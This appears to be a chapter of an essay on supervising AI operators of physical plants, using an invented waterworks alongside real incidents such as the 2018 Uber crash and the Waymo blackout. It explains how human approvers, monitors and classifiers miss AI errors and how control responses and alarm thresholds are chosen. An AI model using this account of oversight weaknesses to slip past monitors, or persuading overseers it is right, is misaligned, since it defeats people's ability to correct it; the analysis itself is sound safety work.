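On 18 March 2018 a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and was still changing its classification 1.2 seconds before the impact. Because the label kept changing, the software never worked out her path. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensor data particularly poor. They say nobody knows how to provide assurance for newer methods either, though these are better.

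A car doesn't need to identify an object to brake for it, which is the argument for adding a second perception system with a simpler job. Bloomfield and Rushby describe that job as marking every object, whatever its kind, and drawing a generous safety margin around it. The main system may classify something ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the simpler one registers only an obstruction and changes lanes in good time. Ideally the second system has its own sensors. Even then, it will share some errors with the main system, and disagreements between the two will regularly cause false alarms.

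Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest checking perception by prediction. The system uses its model to forecast what the sensors will show next, and a large error means the model is wrong somewhere. If a car that has been in view for some time suddenly vanishes, something is probably blocking the view, perhaps a white lorry that the cameras failed to pick out against a bright sky. The system can add the hidden lorry to its model and slow down before any sensor has identified it. This design is promising, though Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for it, and it works only if the forecast is specific enough for sensor readings to contradict it.

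Another way to make perception easier is to limit the conditions a guard has to handle. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term *micro-ODD*, from "operational design domain", for a set of conditions narrow enough that a simple guard can be fully assured. One example is forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour, where radar and a braking rule are enough. A car could carry several such guards for different conditions and a selector to switch between them. The selector also depends on perception, but telling a highway from a city street is much easier than telling a box from a child. At the waterworks, a rain gauge could serve as the selector. In dry weather the engineers would enforce a narrow range of doses, and after heavy rain they would switch to a wider one and have someone test the water by hand.

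### Where perception is the hardest part to guard

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that perception is harder to guard than action, and write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". A program can check an action by calculating its consequences from known physics, but to check what a system perceives, it would need independent knowledge of what is really there. A program with that knowledge would hardly need the system.

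The argument has limited force for most hazards at a waterworks. Level, flow, pressure and chlorine all have conventional instruments, several of them linked by a water balance, and an independent check costs the price of another meter. The difficulty is more often in choosing which readings to compare, as on G-VATL. Even protecting the person in the tank doesn't require a camera, because anyone who climbs in can first padlock the pump's power switch and keep the key. Perception becomes the weak point where no instrument exists, for example with a contaminant that nobody thought to test for, and a learned monitor may be the best available in such cases.

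A self-driving car has no simple physical lock that can protect pedestrians, so its monitor does seem to need to understand the scene. Bloomfield and Rushby take seriously the objection that a car in the last second can only brake or swerve, however it got into danger, so a small set of simple emergency guards might cover nearly everything without that understanding. Present equipment doesn't support this. US rules will require automatic emergency braking on new cars by September 2029. When the American Automobile Association tested current versions, built to a lower voluntary standard, they helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against cars crossing at a junction.

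## People as monitors

A worker at the waterworks may smell an overdose of chlorine, hear a pump running dry, or remember that a sensor got dirty last spring. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people combine sound, smell, touch and vibration into a broad sense of what is going on, while AI systems typically rely on a few specialised sensors. People therefore seem well suited to watching for hazards that no instrument measures, and some laws require human oversight of high-risk AI. People also miss errors, in ways that depend on the job they are given.

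### Approving, watching and reviewing

| Job | What the person sees | Time available | What the person must know to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | The proposed command, perhaps with the AI operator's reasons | As long as the plant can wait for the command | What the right command would be |
| Watching and intervening | Readings and alarms while commands take effect | Until nobody can prevent the harm | How the plant should be behaving, and how to stop it |
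| Reviewing afterwards | A record of commands and their results | Hours or days | What results the commands should have had |

The invented waterworks sends 1,000 commands a day, so someone who approves them all has about 86 seconds for each. The doubled chlorine dose is hard to reject in that time because the approver would have to know that the sensor is dirty.

Approval screens also differ in how much they show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of people who approve or deny an AI agent's actions, compares four screens. The barest omits even the details of the action, which at a waterworks would include the size of a chemical dose. The fullest shows the details, the relevant policy, the earlier actions and their combined effect. Earlier actions matter because a series of permitted commands can have a forbidden result, as when an AI operator drains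 a reservoir a little at a time.

A watcher doesn't delay commands but has to notice trouble as it develops. A reviewer is too late to prevent today's overdose but can still stop an error that repeats. With the doubled dose, the chlorine tank empties twice as fast as usual, which stands out in a week's record even if each command looked sensible at the time.

### Attention when errors are rare

Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites vigilance experiments for this limit and concludes that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults. An automatic alarm has to do it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers have traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but she notes that people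 can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

At the waterworks, a worker on an eight-hour shift would see about 333 commands, and on most shifts none of them would be wrong. With nothing else to do, the worker would stop concentrating on the screen, but adding other duties would lead the worker to stop looking at it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, finds that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention.

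Airline pilots have more training in monitoring than most people, and they work in pairs so that one can check the other. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, measured how well this works on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights from the cockpit at three airlines and noted every departure from procedure, however small. He recorded 899, an average of 15 a flight. The crews corrected or discussed only 18 per cent of them.

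| Departure from procedure | Observed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Error at the panel that sets the autopilot | 18 | 14 |
| System not set up properly | 62 | 32 |
| Late or missing call-out to the other pilot | 211 | 12 |
| Checklist used to do the task instead of to check it | 48 | 1 |
| Missing verification | 113 | 1 |

A monitor's own lapses are among the hardest errors to catch because they often have no visible effect. Dismukes and Berman suggest that flight crews catch the deviations from procedure that have obvious consequences. An air traffic controller who gets the wrong answer will call back, but nothing happens when a pilot fails to verify a setting that was already correct. Similarly, staff at a waterworks would notice if the wrong pump started, but not if a colleague approved a command without reading it.

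The 18 per cent doesn't measure the share of dangerous errors that crews catch. Some of the departures may have been appropriate, and in a sample of 31 flights, 89 per cent had no effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Another 9 per cent put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as a wrong speed or heading. There was only one observer, so nobody could test how reliable the notes were. A different programme of cockpit observations found that crews caught 36 per cent of errors, and a simulator study found 63 per cent, which still leaves more than a third uncaught. Dismukes and Berman's 18 per cent is lower probably because they counted trivial departures and because real flights have pressures that simulators don't fully reproduce.

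### Deference to a machine that is usually right

A monitor who notices an error also has to speak up. In the cockpit study, captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 per cent of the flying pilot's deviations, but first officers, who rank below them, caught only 12.1 per cent. Some first officers probably saw more than they mentioned, since a junior pilot who keeps pointing out harmless lapses can make a cockpit tense.

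People can also defer to a machine through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends or to assume that all is well because it has raised no alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby write that people typically either ignore automation or trust it completely. Bainbridge describes a deeper difficulty in asking operators to judge whether an automatic controller's decisions are good when it was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. She calls this "an impossible task".

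Her argument is strongest when the person has only the same information as the machine. Suppose the AI operator gets 1 command in 1,000 wrong, and a worker who calculates the dose independently gets 1 in 20 wrong. In 100,000 commands, the worker alone will be right about 95 times and the AI operator alone about 4,995 times, so when they disagree, the worker is right about once in 54 times. A sensible worker who has noticed this will defer to the AI operator and so won't catch its errors.

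A new measurement settles the disagreement better than either party's judgement. But these rates produce about 51 disagreements a day, so the worker could test the water only if most commands did not need approval.

People can also be wrong to overrule a machine or its instruments. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of British Midland Flight 92, a Boeing 737-400, and smoke entered the cabin. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that on earlier models of the 737, smoke would have suggested trouble in the right engine because of how the ventilation worked. The pilots shut down the right engine, although several instruments had correctly indicated the left one. The damaged engine then failed, and 47 people died in the crash near Kegworth. A worker at the waterworks could make the same kind of mistake in the rainstorm by rejecting a quadrupled dose that the water needs.

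Bloomfield and Rushby think that people and AI will often judge each other poorly because they form different pictures of the world. An AI that explains its own reasoning won't fix this if the person's picture is wrong. They suggest that an AI co-pilot should also work out what the pilot wrongly believes and point the pilot to the instruments that contradict it. This may help with a pilot's mistakes, but the same persuasion would make a mistaken AI operator harder to stop.

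### Skills that fade without use

To disagree with a command, a person needs to know how the plant behaves, and most people learn this by running it. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only monitored for years may go back to controlling the process like a beginner. Operators also forget what they know about the plant, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace that knowledge.

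Lisanne Bainbridge worried in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. A waterworks that adopts an AI operator will probably supervise it best in the first years, while its staff still remember how to dose the water themselves. A trial over those years would overestimate how well people will supervise the system later.

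Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant, including what has changed in the last hour and what is due to happen next. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this. A supervisor who looks at the screen only when a request appears doesn't have this knowledge.

Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She describes pure monitoring as a very boring but very responsible job that gives operators no chance to learn or keep the skills it requires. Switching to manual may have been bad for production, but it would have kept those skills in use.

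### Approval by habit

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and change files on its user's computer. When it asks permission each time, many users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approve 97 per cent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

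A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect approver at the waterworks would accept 99.9 per cent of commands. The important measure is the share of wrong commands that the approver rejects, and Anthropic tested something close to this. The software blog Hyrax reports that people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance didn't decline over a session.

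Anthropic used these results to support making the classifier the default, so an independent test would be valuable. A high block rate is also of little use if the classifier blocks many harmless commands. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument, and it happens quickly. At the waterworks, an approver would reach the fiftieth request after 72 minutes. With 13.6 per cent coverage, approvers would catch one wrong command a week, and with 5 per cent, one every 20 days.

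Many users avoid the work by switching approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it also approves any code hidden inside. The reports include only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval works. They do suggest that users often switch approvals off when they get too many requests, and a plant's staff would be under the same pressure.

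Users of Claude Code behave differently when it presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39 per cent of plans, and Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve single commands with little thought. Some of the rejected plans may have been sound, since people can also send a plan back because they want something slightly different. Still, a plan gives a person something to think about. At the waterworks, a person asked to approve the plan "double the dose because chlorine is low" would at least have reason to ask whether chlorine really is low. Approving the plan wouldn't catch a slip in carrying it out, but an ordinary program can compare each command with the approved plan.

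### Reviewing finished work

Reviewers have more time than approvers and can see results, but they still miss errors that look like good work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and some had such evidence but misread it. In an earlier study with 12 people, participants accepted plausible results without examining them properly and realised this only later.

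Each of these failures could also happen at the waterworks. A reviewer might confirm that every dose was between 1 and 10 litres an hour, a range that includes the doubled dose. The reviewer might never look up how fast the chlorine tank emptied, or might see that it emptied quickly and blame the hot weather, much as the operators at Three Mile Island explained away the hot pipe.

A better display may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. Faster checking is useful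 if the reviewer uses the saved time to examine other evidence. The added confidence could do harm at a critical control, because a confident reviewer is less likely to look for that evidence.

### When one failure brings another

On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus with its cabin pressure system set to manual, apparently left that way after maintenance. As Dismukes and Berman recount, the pilots missed the setting in their preflight preparations and again in two checklists. They mistook the cabin pressure warning for a different one and lost consciousness, and all 121 people aboard died. If pilots missed such a setting in one of every 100 checks, and the checks were independent, they would miss it in all three only once in a million times. But the same two pilots made all three checks, and whatever led them to overlook the switch the first time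 probably led them to overlook it again.

Engineers who estimate the risk of human error at nuclear plants have a standard way to allow for this, from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). Let k be the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing else has gone wrong. If an earlier task has failed, the probability of a second failure depends on how closely the tasks are linked. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out the handbook's five formulas. The last column gives the result when k is 1 per cent.

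| Dependence | Probability that the second task also fails | With k = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

At the waterworks, the earlier task is the AI operator's choice of command and the later one is the person's check. A person who would miss 1 per cent of wrong commands when judging them independently will miss about 50 per cent under high dependence. All five formulas have the form

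a + (1 − a) × k,

where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In effect, the first failure guarantees the second in a share a of cases, and in the rest the second person judges independently. Under high dependence, therefore, training the checker hardly helps. Cutting k from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the miss rate only from 50.5 to 50.05 per cent. Cutting a from a half to a seventh lowers it to 15 per cent, even if the checker is no more skilled than before.

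A second human checker also adds less than people tend to assume. Two independent checkers who each miss 1 per cent of errors would together miss 1 in 10,000. If the second is highly dependent on the first, perhaps because they discuss the command before either has decided, the pair would miss about 1 in 200.

These values of a had no documented basis. Yang and Park point out that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. The two researchers have begun to estimate a from experiments in which students started up a reactor on a simplified simulator. In their eight example pairs of actions, a ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, and the estimates are probably too high because all eight pairs had at least one joint failure. The experiments also tested one person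 doing two tasks, not one person checking another person or an AI.

Their preliminary analysis did find that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the display. If that holds up, it is a reason to give a checker a different screen from the one showing the AI operator's readings. For now, the formulas are most useful for showing how much depends on the value of a. A checker who knows the pump may judge almost independently in the wrong-unit example, but one who sees only the dirty sensor's reading is close to complete dependence.

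### Supervision that gives people a chance

Much of this evidence arguably comes from supervision that nobody could do well. People who must approve hundreds of uninformative requests will miss errors, and so will people who watch a quiet screen for eight hours. A waterworks could organize its supervision differently.

The supervisor could get independent information by testing the water with a kit and deciding whether it needs more chlorine before seeing the AI operator's dose. The test could reveal a dirty sensor, which even a careful reading of the request would not. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the work. Independent judgement takes enough effort that it is practical only for a small number of decisions.

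So the waterworks would also have to send fewer commands for approval. Suppose a program lets routine commands through and refers 20 a day to a person, who can then spend ten minutes on each. If half of the wrong commands are among those 20, the person sees one wrong command in 40 instead of one in 1,000. If the person catches 80 per cent of them, total coverage is

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4,

or 40 per cent. That is about three times what the testers of Claude Code achieved, for a fiftieth of the requests. The limit is the choice of commands, because a person can't catch a wrong command that the program treats as routine. A rule that refers only unusual doses would let the doubled dose through. A rule that refers any large change from the previous dose would catch it, unless the sensor got dirty so slowly that the dose crept up.

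Managers can also plant errors. A program inserts false requests among the real ones, blocks them from reaching the pumps, and tells the supervisor immediately after each decision that the request was planted. Nine planted errors a day would give staff one to find every two or three hours, and would show managers how many the staff miss. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. Announcing each test afterwards partly answers this objection, since the supervisor learns that the error wasn't the AI operator's. The planted errors have to include mistakes as well as slips, because staff who are tested only with wrong units will get practice only at checking units.

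Dismukes and Berman recommend formal rules for when a monitoring pilot must speak up, and mentoring for new first officers. The equivalent at a plant would be to let the most junior worker pause a command without having to prove it wrong. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't possible. She also suggests that the computer make decisions using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. For a language model, this could mean making fewer, larger decisions, each shown with the readings it relies on.

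There is a plausible reason for each of these measures, but none of the studies above tested them together. Even if they worked as well as in the example, they would give 40 per cent coverage, far below the 99.9 per cent that the waterworks needs. Well-designed human supervision is worth having mainly because a person can find mistakes that other checks miss, but it can't be the only safeguard.

### When a person is too slow

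If a plant needs a new command every second, nobody can approve each one. A person who watches and intervenes has the time to harm minus the delay before the error becomes visible:

time for the person = time to harm − delay before a sign appears.

At the small balancing tank, the water rises 2 centimetres a second with the pump at full speed, and 4.80 metres is the last safe level at which to stop the pump. The water takes 7.5 seconds to reach that level from an alarm set at 4.65 metres, but the reading may be 5 seconds old, which leaves a person as little as 2.5 seconds to hear the alarm, understand it and press the button. The Lion Air pilots needed more than three seconds to respond to MCAS. The engineers could set the alarm lower, but each extra minute for the person would mean lowering it by 1.2 metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's depth, so a float switch is the better choice.

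With the chlorine overdose, as few as 25 minutes may remain once the second sensor shows the problem. Suppose a worker needs 5 minutes to respond and reach the controls, 10 to test the water, and 5 to close the main. That takes 20 minutes, which leaves only 5 to spare. A worker on call at home, a 15-minute drive away, would take too long. So might someone who hasn't been following the plant and needs 15 minutes or more to understand what is happening there.

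The worker could close the main first and test the water afterwards, which takes 10 minutes instead of 20. Bainbridge describes such practised responses as a way to "buy time", and says they require frequent training on a realistic simulator and a good knowledge of how the system can fail. They work for failures someone has foreseen. The operator has to diagnose an unfamiliar failure first, so manual shutdown is an option only if the process can be left for several minutes.

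Bainbridge argues that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concludes that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

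## What happens after a check raises an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if a suitable response follows in time. Engineers can choose the response in advance, and the choice matters as much as the check. A response that is safe at one plant can be dangerous at another, and even a sensible response can do damage if the alarm was false.

### Six ways to respond

The simplest response is to *block the command*, which leaves the equipment at its present setting. This is safe as long as the present setting is safe. Blocking also prevents any good the command would have done, so in the rainstorm a false alarm that blocks the larger dose leaves the water under-treated. It can also interrupt a sequence of commands. If the AI operator has already closed one outlet of the storage tank, and a program then blocks the command to open the other, the tank starts to fill.

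A program can *prompt the AI operator again* and include the reason for the rejection. This works best when the error is a slip and the plant can wait. Retrying takes time, and a later attempt may pass the check even though it is based on the same wrong idea. The retries also need a limit. In the framework that Vyas and Mercangöz propose, a cautious fallback program or a person takes control when that limit is reached, though their heater trial had no such fallback.

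*Holding the last setting* means ignoring the AI operator for a while and leaving the control where it is. This suits slow equipment and short interruptions, but conditions in the plant can still change while the setting stays the same. If the dosing pump stays at 2 litres an hour while the flow in the main falls by half overnight, the concentration of chlorine doubles. Holding the last setting also prolongs the error if that setting was wrong to begin with.

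A *backup controller* can adjust to changes, so it can run the plant longer. The waterworks could use a program that doses in proportion to the flow and ignores the chlorine sensor. The town would lose whatever the AI operator did better, such as responding to organic matter after rain. The backup fails if it takes over too late to recover, or if it relies on the same faulty reading as the AI operator.

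A *shutdown* interrupts production and brings the risks of a restart. It is safe if the plant can stay stopped without harm, but some plants need continued care to do so. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down almost at once, but its core later melted because the fuel kept giving off heat.

The last response is to *hand over to a person*. This is safe only if the person has enough time, knows the state of the plant and accepts control. It requires staff to be available at all hours. A handover can also fail without anyone noticing, if the AI operator has stopped controlling the pump and the person hasn't started. Until the person confirms that they have control, the plant needs another response, such as the backup controller.

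### The timing condition

A response prevents the harm if

detection + decision + action < time to harm.

Each term should be the longest plausible time, since a response that is fast enough on average will sometimes be late.

After the wrong-unit overdose, the waterworks has 40 minutes before the water reaches the first house, and the second chlorine sensor may take 15 of those minutes to show the problem. By then, stopping the dosing pump is not enough, because 75 cubic metres of overdosed water are already in the main. A worker or a program also has to close a valve just before the first house, which takes 5 minutes, and then flush the main.

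| Response to the sensor's alarm | Detection | Decision | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program closes the valve | 15 min | 0 min | 5 min | 20 min |
| A worker on site goes to the controls, tests the water and closes the valve | 15 min | 15 min | 5 min | 35 min |
| The AI operator gets six attempts of a minute each to correct the problem, then the worker takes over | 15 min | 21 min | 5 min | 41 min |

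The third arrangement is a minute too slow, even if the worker does everything right. Calling the worker at the same time as asking the AI operator would bring the total back to 35 minutes. The valve has to start closing by minute 35, so the waterworks could also have a program close it at minute 34 unless the worker has cancelled the alarm. If nobody answers, the town is then safe, but a false alarm will cut off its water.

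The time to harm can also change from day to day. On a hot afternoon the main may carry 450 cubic metres an hour instead of 300, and the water will reach the first house in about 27 minutes. Detection also speeds up, to about 12 minutes, but the worker still needs 20 minutes to test the water and close the valve. The total of 32 minutes is now too long, and only the automatic valve, at 17 minutes, still meets the condition.

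### Safe states and commands that can't be undone

If a plant has a safe state, engineers can make the protective response easy to trigger. Littlewood and Rushby describe the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two protection systems. The primary runs about 100,000 lines of code, and the secondary is much simpler and hard-wired. Either can shut down the reactor on its own. This makes a missed shutdown less likely, but it may make unnecessary shutdowns more likely. Since the reactor is safe when shut down, the main loss from an unnecessary shutdown is the electricity the plant would have generated.

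A town's water supply has to keep running, so the same arrangement would give the town two ways to lose its water. When an alarm is raised, it is usually better to reduce what the plant does, for example by switching to the proportional dosing program or supplying the town from stored water. Either gives the staff a few hours to find the fault. Shutting the plant down completely should require stronger evidence, or a hazard worse than having no water.

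Some commands are easier to undo than others. The AI operator can return a pump to its old speed in seconds, but a reservoir that it drains in a night may take a week to refill. Many commands can be undone only for a while. The staff can flush overdosed water out of the main until it reaches the first house, but after that they can only warn people not to drink it. If the plant can return to its old condition before any harm occurs, it makes sense to let a command through and watch the result. If it can't, the slow and expensive checks should run before the command takes effect, because an alarm afterwards comes too late.

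### Delays, rate limits and stages

The waterworks can give a reviewer more time by making commands take effect more slowly. The simplest way is a *delay*. If every change of dose waits ten minutes before it reaches the pump, the reviewer has ten minutes to check it before any overdosed water enters the main. The delay also holds up correct commands, so in the rainstorm the town gets ten more minutes of under-treated water.

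A *rate limit* restricts how fast a setting may change. Suppose the dose may rise by at most 0.2 litres an hour each minute, and the second sensor raises an alarm at 1.2 milligrams per litre. When the AI operator orders 120 litres an hour because of the wrong unit, the dose starts at 2 and reaches the alarm level after 5 minutes. The water takes another 10 minutes to reach the sensor, and the next reading may come 5 minutes after that. By then the dose is 6 litres an hour, which gives 2.4 milligrams per litre instead of 48. The alarm comes 5 minutes later than without the limit, but the overdose is far smaller. The limit also slows correct changes, so the increase from 2 to 8 litres an hour needed in the rainstorm would take half an hour.

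In *staged execution*, the AI operator makes part of the change and waits for the result. In the dirty-sensor example, it believes that the usual dose gives only 0.4 milligrams per litre, and it wants to double the dose. A program could first let it raise the dose to 2.5 litres an hour. If the AI operator were right, the concentration would then be 0.5, but the second sensor shows 1.0, so the program cancels the rest of the increase. The first stage has to be large enough that its effect can be told apart from the sensor's ordinary error, and small enough to be harmless if the command is wrong. For some commands, no first stage meets both conditions.

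All three methods can do harm in an emergency, when the plant may need a large change immediately. Engineers can exempt emergency commands from the limits, but the exemption will then also apply when the AI operator wrongly identifies an emergency.

### The displays that went blank

On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the monitor treated a real roll as bad data and removed information that the pilots needed. *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter to the aviation regulator from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes this response. Whenever a value such as roll, pitch or airspeed changed faster than a set limit, the computers that drew the main displays reset and tested themselves for several seconds, which kept unreliable data off the screens.

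White diagonal lines replaced the displays as the aircraft rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet. The captain said the lines lasted two to three seconds, and the first officer said they appeared "when the situation was at its gravest". While the lines were showing, the pilots had only their standby instruments for attitude, speed and altitude.

The false alarm didn't cause the stall. According to NTSB (1997), the probable cause was that the crew let the airspeed fall too far and then used poor recovery technique. But the response to the alarm was badly suited to the situation in which a false alarm was most likely, because the limit was reasonable for ordinary flight and an aircraft exceeds it mainly when it is out of control. Having several displays didn't help, because the computers reacted to the same real motion. A milder response, such as leaving the readings on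 the screen and marking them as doubtful, would have done less harm if the data was good. The NTSB asked for new software that wouldn't reset during such an upset, and for a warning to pilots in the meantime.

The same letter describes another alert that was too weak. Both pilots said that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, was on and set to hold 210 knots. The flight recorder showed that it was off when they levelled out, and the speed fell to about 170. The signs that it was off were an amber label and three green bars that had gone out. On some other airliners, a warning flashes or sounds until the pilot presses a button to confirm that they have control. An AI operator that hands control of a pump to a worker should require the same kind of confirmation.

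### One second without braking

Designers who want to avoid acting on false alarms may make the response wait for more evidence. Uber did this in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to the NTSB's final report, an emergency that required very hard braking triggered *action suppression*, in which the system held back the braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the person in the driver's seat took over. Uber said it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

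That concern was reasonable. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. It gives no figure for how many followed needless braking.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | The radar detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
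| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | The system recognised an emergency and began the one-second wait, with no alert |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The wait ended, an alert sounded, and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The driver took the steering wheel |

A second rule allowed maximum braking only if it could still prevent the collision, so the car never braked hard. The two rules combined badly because waiting one second can make an avoidable collision unavoidable. At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres in that time.

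Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second wait began. If it had immediately braked up to its limit of 7 metres per second squared, increasing the force as quickly as Uber later allowed, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 20 to 25 mph instead of 39. It could also have braked moderately while it verified the hazard. That would have slowed the car during that second and been less dangerous than hard braking if the alarm was false.

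Uber relied on the driver as the main safeguard in an emergency, but the alert gave her only 0.2 seconds to react. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. METRO Magazine reports that the NTSB found an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. To do so, she would have had to spot the danger herself rather than wait for the alert.

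The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had also fitted automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for ranking conflicting commands. A plant with several automatic responses also needs a rule for which one takes priority.

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision, and kept Volvo's braking system on. It told the NTSB that needless hard braking had not increased. Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop and had made many other changes, so this is weak evidence about what would happen on faster roads. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original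 time of impact, so better perception gained far more time than removing the wait could have.

### Where to set the alarm threshold

Whether a plant should respond to a suspicion depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a command is wrong, M the average cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If the response always prevents the harm, the plant should respond when

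p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

Suppose a missed error costs the waterworks $10,000 on average, with most wrong commands doing little harm and a few doing a great deal. Holding a command while a program runs another simulation costs $20 and is worth doing when the probability of an error exceeds 0.2 per cent. Having a worker test the water costs $100 and is worth doing above 1 per cent. Closing the main briefly costs $1,000 and is worth doing above 9 per cent.

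In practice, the engineers often choose among a few settings of an alarm. With 1,000 commands a day, one of them wrong, three invented settings would have these average daily costs:

| Setting | Wrong commands caught | False alarms a day | Hold and simulate | Test the water | Close the main |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 50 | $1,500 | $5,500 | $50,500 |
| Medium | 80% | 10 | $2,200 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
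| Insensitive | 50% | 1 | $5,020 | $5,100 | $6,000 |

For example, the medium setting misses 0.2 wrong commands a day, which costs $2,000, and ten water tests add $1,000. Each setting is cheapest for one of the responses. An alarm that only holds a command can therefore be very sensitive, while one that closes the main should require much more evidence. A plant can use both, holding the command on weak evidence and closing the main on strong evidence.

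A response is worth less if it often comes too late. If it arrives in time in only half of all cases, M is halved in the formula, and the threshold for closing the main rises from 9 to 17 per cent. The formula also needs a reliable value of p, and an AI operator's stated confidence may not provide one. Finally, the formula assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, however many there are, which is not true when many machines respond to the same event.

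### Cautious stops across a whole city

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. One waiting car causes little disruption. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

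In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark lights. At about 5 pm the requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 Waymo suspended its service. Over the whole period, it logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that not all of these stops were at dark lights. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

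*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city concedes it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and it thinks its records miss many incidents. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because turning away new passengers didn't move cars that were already stuck.

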